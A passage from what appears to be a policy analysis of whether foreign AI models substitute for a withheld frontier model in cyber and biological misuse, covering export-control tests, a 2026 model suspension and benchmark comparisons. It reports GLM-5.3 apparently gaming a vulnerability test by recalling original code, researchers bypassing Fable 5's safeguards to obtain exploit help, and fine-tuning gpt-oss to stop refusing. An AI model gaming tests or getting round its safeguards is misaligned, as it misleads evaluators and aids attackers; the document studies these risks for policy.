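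Requiring a sufficient quantity makes sense for machine tools, because a foreign factory that makes ten a year can't replace an American supplier of thousands. One public upload of a model's weights can supply everyone, but computing power can still run short. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. For a downloadable model, an evaluator should therefore ask how many attempts attackers could make with the chips they own or rent. Getting one useful answer takes little computing power, but searching millions of lines of code with many copies of the model could take a great deal.

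BIS has a looser test for speeding up licences to countries outside its list of "controlled countries". The foreign product needs only "similar" quality, but it must be available "without effective restrictions". This availability condition suits downloadable weights better than a count of units does. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, and SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai's promise of "no regional limits". Hosted access may fail the condition because a host can turn customers away.

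Requiring a foreign source makes sense in trade policy, since the government can restrict a second American exporter as easily as the first. It makes much less sense for misuse, because an attacker who can download a US open-weight model or subscribe to an older closed one already has a substitute that the export rule would exclude. The evaluator should therefore count alternatives from any country. The evaluator should still ask, as BIS does, how far a foreign product relies on US technology and components, because the US may be able to interrupt a supply that depends on them.

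A finding of foreign availability can be narrow and temporary. When a company contests a denied licence, a successful claim covers only the products, countries and quantities listed in it, and BIS may review a finding if conditions change. The President can also keep a control despite foreign availability for six months, and extend it by up to twelve more, while the US government negotiates with the supplier's government to end the supply. If the negotiations fail, BIS removes the licence requirement. AI models would need a faster procedure. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight systems are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a substitute could appear while officials were still deciding whether one existed.

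### Switching to a model and building one

People who lose access to W may switch to an existing model. Their demand may also lead a developer to build a new model or improve an old one. An evaluator can test an existing model today, but the effects of new development may take months or years to appear.

Competition economists measure switching with a diversion ratio, the share of customers leaving one product who move to a particular alternative. For misuse, the ratio is

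diversion ratio = attackers who move from W to S ÷ attackers who lose access to W

Suppose 100,000 people lose access to W and 100 of them were misusing it. If 30,000 move to S, the diversion ratio for all users is 30 per cent. The ratio for those 100 could be 90 per cent if they value privacy, or 5 per cent if they relied on W being easy to use. Market-share data would look almost identical in both cases.

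The best evidence of switching would be account records that follow the same customers before, during and after a restriction, with customers who never used W as a comparison group. Companies that route requests to many models may hold such records. Download counts are much weaker evidence, because an automated system may download the same file every day, and a single download can serve a whole company. To learn about attackers, an evaluator would need investigations that identify the model used in an attack, or forum posts in which hackers say what they used before.

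To tell whether the restriction prompted new development, the evaluator needs to know what the developer was planning beforehand. Training budgets, hiring records and the date training began would help. So would evidence that the developer began releasing models faster than before, or that new customers were paying for its next model.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, may be an example. The R Street Institute reports that Sakana designed a system called Fugu specifically to work around access restrictions, and that by the company's own account it matches Mythos and Fable. Security fears could also motivate development. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, argued that China should develop its own equivalent of Mythos, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, but his argument doesn't show that anyone has funded such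 a project.

Developing better substitutes could add more risk than switching does. Switching affects people who would otherwise have used W, but any attacker can use a better open-weight model, including attackers who never had access to W. Legitimate customers may have paid for the improvement, so data on which models ordinary businesses switch to can help assess the risk of future misuse, even if none of those businesses misuses a model.

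### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the other dates on the American side:

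| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | The order arrives, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 13 June | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to subscribers to its coding plan |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 26 June | The government allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
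| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

According to Willison, Z.ai opened hosted access to GLM-5.2 on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. R Street gives the first date as the release date, and CAISI gives the second. The later date matters for an attacker who wants to run the model privately. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. The public waited until 1 July for Fable 5, but some American organisations had permission to use Mythos 5 from 26 June. R Street's statement that both models were down worldwide for 18 days does not account for this permission. Fortune (2026) notes that the government's letter of 26 June did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

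It was 5:21 a.m. on 13 June in Beijing, where Z.ai is based, when the order reached Anthropic. Nobody could train a 753-billion-parameter model within hours or days, so the suspension did not cause Z.ai to build GLM-5.2. At most, it affected when the model was released and how much attention it received. R Street says that Z.ai's founder took advantage of the moment by publicly lamenting the restriction.

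The suspension could have influenced Z.ai's next version, GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model and that every gain comes from post-training, the additional training a developer gives a model after the main run. Z.ai could have done that work after June. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. But Z.ai had released several versions of GLM-5 before the suspension, and it might have produced GLM-5.3 just as soon without it.

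The evidence here doesn't establish that the suspension made users switch. R Street argues that restrictions redirect people to models like GLM-5.2, but it gives no usage figures. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that some American companies chose Chinese models to save money, which would have been a reason to switch without any suspension. The rush for Kimi K3 came in July, after Fable 5 had returned.

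Even good usage data would be hard to interpret, because GLM-5.2 appeared at almost the same time as Fable 5 disappeared, and new models attract users regardless. An evaluator could compare use of GLM-5.2 in its first weeks with use of GLM-5.1 in its own first weeks, and check whether use of GLM-5.2 fell after 1 July. A sudden rise on 13 June in the use of models that were already available would be better evidence of switching. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so most of its users could return to what they had used the week before. For many of Anthropic's customers this was probably Opus 4.8, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes remained available.

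There is even less evidence that attackers switched. The hackers who discussed GLM-5.2 on Russian-language platforms may never have used Fable 5, and R Street gives no evidence that losing it led them to GLM-5.2. Ding and Anderson do not link the attacks that used DeepSeek's model to the suspension either.

Attackers may have had little reason to move to a foreign model, because several American models could already do the task that prompted the suspension. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration. Seven of the eight models it names as able to write the demonstration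 are American, including Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted to restore access to Fable 5. The test covered only the vulnerabilities in one report, and it can't show that the same models would replace Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. But only selected partners had access to Mythos 5 before the order, so attackers outside those organisations lost no access when it was suspended.

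### Distillation and chips

The substitute available today may depend partly on American technology, possibly through distillation. If a Chinese developer trains its models on the outputs of American ones, withholding W also removes material that the developer could have used to build W's substitute. This affects λ, Commey's rate at which attackers find an adequate substitute. Earlier American models were public, so Chinese developers could distil them. If distillation helped Chinese models catch up, an evaluator who estimates λ from how quickly they did so would set it too high for a model that outsiders cannot query, and would underestimate how long withholding that model delays attackers.

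The News International reports that in March 2026 Anthropic added code to Claude Code, its programming tool, to identify users who were in China or had ties to Chinese AI developers. Anthropic described this as a measure against distillation and promised to remove it. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, effective 10 July. The episode is evidence that Anthropic was worried about distillation, but it doesn't establish that any particular Chinese model was made that way.

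To support an allegation of distillation, an accuser would need something like records of accounts that sent many systematic queries, a link between those accounts and the developer, and dates that fit the model's training. A model calling itself Claude is weaker evidence, because developers collect training text from the internet and Claude wrote some of it. Even proof of distillation would not show how capable the model would have been without it.

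A foreign substitute may also depend on access to chips. The US has restricted Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that limited computing power makes open release more attractive to Chinese developers, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. Export controls may therefore slow the training of Chinese models while encouraging developers to publish the weights, which attackers can use without supervision.

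Some of those other companies are American. Z.ai sells its models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The US government could probably restrict access to a Chinese substitute through such companies without Beijing's help, though it couldn't control private copies.

A newer US rule concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* describes the interim rule, which BIS released on 16 November 2026. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that would give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If the rule works, it could slow the training of future models, but it would do little to stop a criminal group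 from running GLM-5.2 on a few dozen rented chips.

### Whether Beijing will keep allowing open release

Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights but has so far judged the risk acceptable. Open models bring Chinese developers attention and business. Officials may also believe that American companies, because they are ahead, will run into new dangers first and give China time to react. Webster expects Beijing to intervene when risks it can't mitigate outweigh these benefits.

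By July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month discussing possible limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Outlook India, citing Reuters, reported that the possible restrictions covered both open-weight and closed models and could extend to unreleased ones.

The ministry's draft of 16 October is more specific. As Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises it, exporters would need a licence for the core technology of a model, including its weights, if the model meets any of these conditions:

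- its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top 10 in certain capabilities at the time of export

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would meet the second condition. GLM-5.2 is much smaller but might meet one of the others. According to the Straits Times, the size threshold applies to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could endanger national security or public safety if it leaked. But the law firm Akin treats training data and model size as separate grounds for control, as does JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

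The effect on open release is hard to predict. Akin notes that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source publication, and that other open-source exports may qualify for automatic authorisation. Copies already online would therefore stay outside the controls, but a developer about to publish new weights might have to apply first. If approval is automatic, little would change, but if officials examine each application, they could stop a release. JT&N warns companies not to rely on the proposed exemptions before the rules are final. Companies already have to register before licensing the weights of a listed model for use abroad, a requirement in force since 16 October.

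The draft would control the deployment of a restricted model on foreign servers, but not access through apps and programming interfaces. This could move foreign users towards services that a Chinese provider can monitor. An attacker who depends on privacy would then find the substitute much less attractive, though an ordinary business might hardly notice the change.

Substitute models for use in cyberattacks may become scarce sooner than others. The draft would ban exports of some attack tools and require licences for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery above certain benchmarks. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Commercial strategy can also change the supply. Webster says that Alibaba offered its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through an interface, then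 published the weights of the Qwen 3.8 version. It has since withheld the weights of its newest flagship.

A hacker who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful can keep using Kimi K3, which CAISI found stronger than GLM-5.2 on preliminary cyber tests. The newest Chinese model may therefore be the wrong one to compare with W. If China stopped open releases, attackers would still have the last published generation while the withheld models kept improving. An evaluator should record the exact version of S and the date they chose it, and choose again when a developer publishes a stronger model or China issues its final rules.

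## Compare what the two models can do

After choosing a substitute, the evaluator can give S and W the same tasks and compare the results, though these are only proxies for uplift. Most published comparisons of US and Chinese models work this way, and nearly all the detailed ones concern cyberattacks.

### Giving both models a fair test

A fair comparison gives both models the same tasks, tools, number of attempts and budget. Evaluators usually measure the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model with more tokens can try more approaches, so a gap between two scores may only reflect a difference in budget.

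Small choices in the set-up can also affect scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. An evaluator who gives every model the same generic prompt may therefore underrate S, since an attacker can copy the developer's recommended settings. CAISI used those settings and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to offer customers.

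To measure the most W can do, the evaluator should switch off its system-level safeguards. Otherwise, a task that W could have completed counts as a failure whenever a classifier blocks it. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without these safeguards, but kept the refusals that developers had trained into the models. This is the right version of W to test if the concern is someone stealing the weights. A public release would normally keep the classifiers on, so the test probably overstates what W would give ordinary users beyond what S gives them.

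### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a direct estimate of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 narrow tasks, including finding flaws, attacking websites and working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally take an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

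GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in February. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months when it also counts a longer test on a simulated network. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

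The estimated lag depends on which closed model the evaluator treats as equivalent. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, places DeepSeek V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the same AISI tasks. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the lag could be as long as eight months. CAISI (2026) also estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but for its overall capabilities.

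A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began in 2023. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind its closest match, but it matched models from two months before those jumps, so an attacker denied Mythos Preview would have found it a much weaker tool. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether later open-weight models will make the same jump.

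The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

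This price advantage may be fairly new. In 2025 CAISI found that a small US model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*.

The test gives both models equal token budgets, so it doesn't account for the extra runs an attacker could buy with the cheaper model. For the cost of one Opus run, an attacker could pay for about 71 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each run had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.97⁷¹, or about 88 per cent. But if DeepSeek V4 Pro lacked a skill that the task required, all 71 runs would fail. An evaluator should therefore report results for equal spending as well as equal tokens, and check whether extra attempts help.

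### Why the gap is wider on long attacks

AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. The model starts from a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a leading cyber model even when it came out. Both lags are longer than those on the narrow tasks.

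One possible reason is that small weaknesses add up over a long sequence. Suppose W completes each step 98 per cent of the time and S completes it 95 per cent of the time. If one failure ends the attack, W completes all 32 steps with probability 0.98³², or 52 per cent, and S with probability 0.95³², or 19 per cent. Real models can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, so this example only illustrates how a small gap can grow.

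GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which doesn't look like a steady accumulation of errors. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, a moderately skilled person could do the planning and leave the individual steps to the model, and S might then be nearly as useful for misuse as W. If the model lacked the skill, only someone who already had it could help.

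AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because its tests include far fewer networks than narrow tasks. The networks are also easier to attack than many real ones, since nobody defends them and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 against the leading US models

CAISI's July report compares GLM-5.2 directly with the withheld Mythos Preview. Some of the scores, in per cent, are:

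| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

On the science questions GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview are nearly level, but on ExploitBench they are 36 points apart.

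ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for 16 milestones, which range from early ones, such as reaching the flawed code and making it crash, to the most serious, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target.

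UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) applied the same benchmark to Moonshot's larger model, Kimi K3, which scored 32 per cent compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20. Its score therefore reflects only partial progress, which is of little use to an attacker who needs a working exploit but might be more useful to an expert who could finish the exploit.

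Zero successes in 41 doesn't prove that Kimi K3 could never succeed. If its true success rate on flaws like these were 7 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of failing every time. A rate much above 7 per cent would be hard to reconcile with the result, and the leading models succeeded about half the time.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks without further human help once someone has directed it to and given it initial access.

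The most reliable public models finished in six or seven out of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six. The difference between six successes and one is 50 percentage points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from roughly 15 to 70. Ten attempts per model are therefore enough to conclude that the two success rates differ by more than 10 points on this network, but not to show how large the difference is. An attacker who could make seven independent attempts, each with a one in ten chance of success, would succeed at least once about 52 per cent of the time. On a real network, however, an early failure might alert the defenders and end the attack.

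GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is 21.4 per cent in CAISI's report and 24 per cent in the joint one. Z.ai gives 24.4 per cent, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. CAISI's standard error is 0.9 points. If the joint figure is equally precise, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 25, so the set-ups may have differed in some way that UK AISI and CAISI do not describe. A three-point difference would not change the conclusion here, but it would matter for a margin of 5 points. Comparing W and S within one report is therefore safer than comparing Kimi K3's 32 per cent in the joint report with Mythos Preview's 57.2 per cent in CAISI's.

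### What a gap on CAISI's scale means

CAISI also combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The odds of success are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which works out as e^(θ − δ). When W and S attempt the same task, dividing W's odds by S's removes the difficulty and leaves e^(θ_W − θ_S). CAISI stretches the scale so that a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in odds:

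W's odds ÷ S's odds = 10^(gap ÷ 400)

Suppose W is 200 points ahead and solves a task half the time. W's odds are 1, and 10^(200 ÷ 400) is about 3.16, so S's odds are 1 ÷ 3.16, or 0.316. Its chance of success is 0.316 ÷ 1.316, which is about 24 per cent. The same gap has different effects on easier and harder tasks:

| W's success rate | S, 200 points behind | S, 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|
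| 90% | 74% | 47% |
| 50% | 24% | 9% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% |

With a 200-point gap, the models' success rates differ by 26 percentage points on the middling task but only about 7 on the hard one. A margin of 10 percentage points would make them equivalent on the hard task but not on the middling one, even though W would succeed at the hard task three times as often as the other model. An evaluator can't choose a margin on CAISI's scale without knowing how hard the attacker's task is.

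The method also assumes that the gap between two models is the same on every task, but the scores in CAISI's table suggest it varies. GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles but scored 16.5 points lower on building exploits, a difference hidden by a single number for each model. Kimi K3's number is especially uncertain because it comes from ExploitBench alone, so UK AISI and CAISI give it a wider margin of error than the other models'.

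### Whether older open models reproduced Mythos's findings

These gaps seem to conflict with the report that the security firms Aisle and Vidoc matched Mythos's results using older open-weight models. The R Street Institute quotes Aisle describing these models as "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". But Mythos both found flaws in large codebases and built exploits for them, and an older model might match it at one task and fail at the other.

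How the models searched matters a great deal. An evaluator could give a model:

1. the whole codebase, with no hint that it contains a serious flaw
2. the file or function that contains the flaw
3. the relevant code and a description of the kind of flaw to look for

Mythos found flaws by searching whole codebases. If a test gives a model the relevant function, it measures whether the model can recognise a flaw after someone else has done most of the searching.

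A test that uses only flawed code can't reveal a model's false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A cheap model spots the flaw 90 per cent of the time, but also flags 5 per cent of sound functions. It would look excellent in a test on the flawed function alone, but a search of the whole program would produce about 500 false alarms, and someone would have to find the real flaw among them.

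Running many models in parallel helps with the search but produces more false alarms. A team of experts can handle these if it can check each one automatically, for example by trying to crash the program. A novice might not know how to set up such a check. R Street does not specify how much code each model received, how Aisle and Vidoc chose it or how many false alarms they had to discard. The replication makes it plausible that expert teams could find similar flaws without Mythos, but without those details it doesn't establish that the older models could search as well as Mythos.

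Models can be more capable together than alone. The penetration-testing study *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro alone did not materially improve on earlier open-weight models, but that pairing it with GLM-5.1 made open-weight models as a group materially more capable. If two models each solve 40 per cent of a set of tasks, together they could solve anything from 40 to 80 per cent, depending on how many of the same tasks they both solve.

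The claim that the models match is weaker for exploits. Anthropic reports that, on ExploitBench, every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws it was given. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting two versions of the test together. No other model did so on any, though one had done so on two flaws with a proprietary set of tools. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but the joint British and American test also found a large gap between the leading models and Kimi K3.

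The same distinction explains a later claim about GLM-5.2. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, cites the security company Semgrep and the *Wall Street Journal* for the claim that GLM-5.2 was roughly in the same range as the restricted Claude model at targeted vulnerability detection. That is compatible with it scoring less than half as much as Mythos Preview at building exploits. GLM-5.2 may have been an adequate substitute for attackers who can write their own exploits, but it was not adequate for those who can't.

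A model's memory of public code can also distort these tests. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and used Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3, to look for them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that can recall the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This would probably help less with the decades-old flaws that Mythos found, because the recalled version would contain them too. Irregular's result is still a reason to test W and S on private code, or on flaws that nobody planted.

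### GLM-5.3 and the tests since August

GLM-5.3 changed the comparison with Mythos Preview. Z.ai reports that further post-training raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute independently found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

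Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview did so in 56.

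Mythos Preview succeeded in 13.7 per cent of attempts and the other model in 12.2 per cent, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt is treated as independent, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.4 to +5.3 points. By this rough test, the models are equivalent on this benchmark within a margin of 6 points, but the data do not quite establish equivalence within 5. The result covers only these flaws, which are all in one piece of software.

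The success rate per attempt doesn't show how many different flaws each model can exploit. With ten attempts at each of 41 flaws, 50 successes out of 410 could mean that GLM-5.3 exploits five flaws every time or nearly all of them occasionally. An attacker who wants any way into Chrome needs only one reliable exploit, whereas someone with a particular flaw in mind needs the model to exploit that one. An evaluator should report the number of different flaws exploited alongside the number of successful attempts.

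In Anthropic's second, harder test, models had to take control of a running program in 100 tasks. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent and Mythos Preview on 6 per cent, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. There were too few successes to tell which of the top two models is better, but an attacker would have had much less help on these tasks from Kimi K3 than from GLM-5.3.

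The company also ran more realistic tests, in which researchers using GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. The model combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, starting from public information about two known Chrome flaws, built a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. These are single demonstrations by skilled people, so they show that such results are possible but not how often an attacker would achieve them.

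The models are again less evenly matched on longer attacks. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has seen from an open-weight model. Irregular first saw similar progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical to GLM-5.3's. The newspaper also reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the leading US systems by about four months.

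Chinese models can do better than closed ones at finding software flaws when they are told where to look. In November the security firm A Security gave seven models the same 100 leads in purpose-built web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the real flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both averaged 86 per cent, but only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once over three runs. Excluding the cost of finding the leads, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, against $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. A Security did not test any Anthropic model, so the result helps assess substitutes for publicly available models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but not a substitute for Mythos.

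By the autumn, an attacker who was denied Mythos Preview could get similar help building exploits from GLM-5.3, but one who was denied Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra would probably still have been at a disadvantage, especially in long attacks.

### Why cyber results do not carry over to biology

The evidence on biological misuse is much thinner. AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests, and other results show that the gap between two models can vary by domain. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored 89.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, close to GPT-5's 89.8. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, it scored 50.5 per cent, well below GPT-5's 65.6.

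GPQA Diamond, on which GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview nearly tied, includes some biology, but it is only a multiple-choice test. CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed protocol would score highly even if it were wrong. The result is therefore evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards, but it can't establish that the model would give an attacker useful help.

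Training may also affect the gap differently in each field. A computer can check within minutes whether an exploit works, so a developer can give a model thousands of automatically marked practice tasks. Z.ai's gains from post-training alone suggest how quickly a cyber gap can close this way. Checking a laboratory protocol takes people, materials and often weeks, so a Chinese developer might take longer to catch up in practical biology than in hacking. But if most novices fail for lack of physical skill, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests, W and S could be almost equally useless to them even if W has more knowledge of biology.

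An evaluator could compare W and S by giving them the same real laboratory problems, such as photographs and notes from failed but harmless experiments, and having specialists mark the advice without knowing which model wrote it. For a text-only model like GLM-5.2, a novice would need to describe the photographs in writing, and the model's score should reflect anything the novice leaves out. If W scored higher, the evaluator could run a human trial on the step where W's advice seemed most useful.

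## Compare worst cases: OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The tests so far mostly compare models as their developers built them. An attacker who downloads a model's weights can train it further for harm, so a comparison of W with S should include what each model could do after such training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attempted this before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, then compared it with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. This was an early published attempt to base a release decision partly on foreign substitutes. Here gpt-oss was W, the model OpenAI might have withheld, and the Chinese models were the candidates for S.

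### The question and the assumed attacker

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, estimated potential harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates are little help in estimating the harm an attacker could do after training the model to stop refusing.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers both absolute and marginal risk. On absolute risk, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On marginal risk, OpenAI asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

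The assumed attacker has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. This attacker still can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, so depends on someone else publishing one. Few criminals have such resources, so the study tests something close to the worst case. But METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the method, notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. An attacker could then download the improved version without paying for the training.

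Outsiders can't check the finding on absolute risk because OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it chose them.

### What OpenAI measured in biology

OpenAI tested gpt-oss as released, after training it to stop refusing, and after further training to improve its ability in biology. It also tested versions with and without a web browser. The training to stop refusing cut the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, with little effect on general ability.

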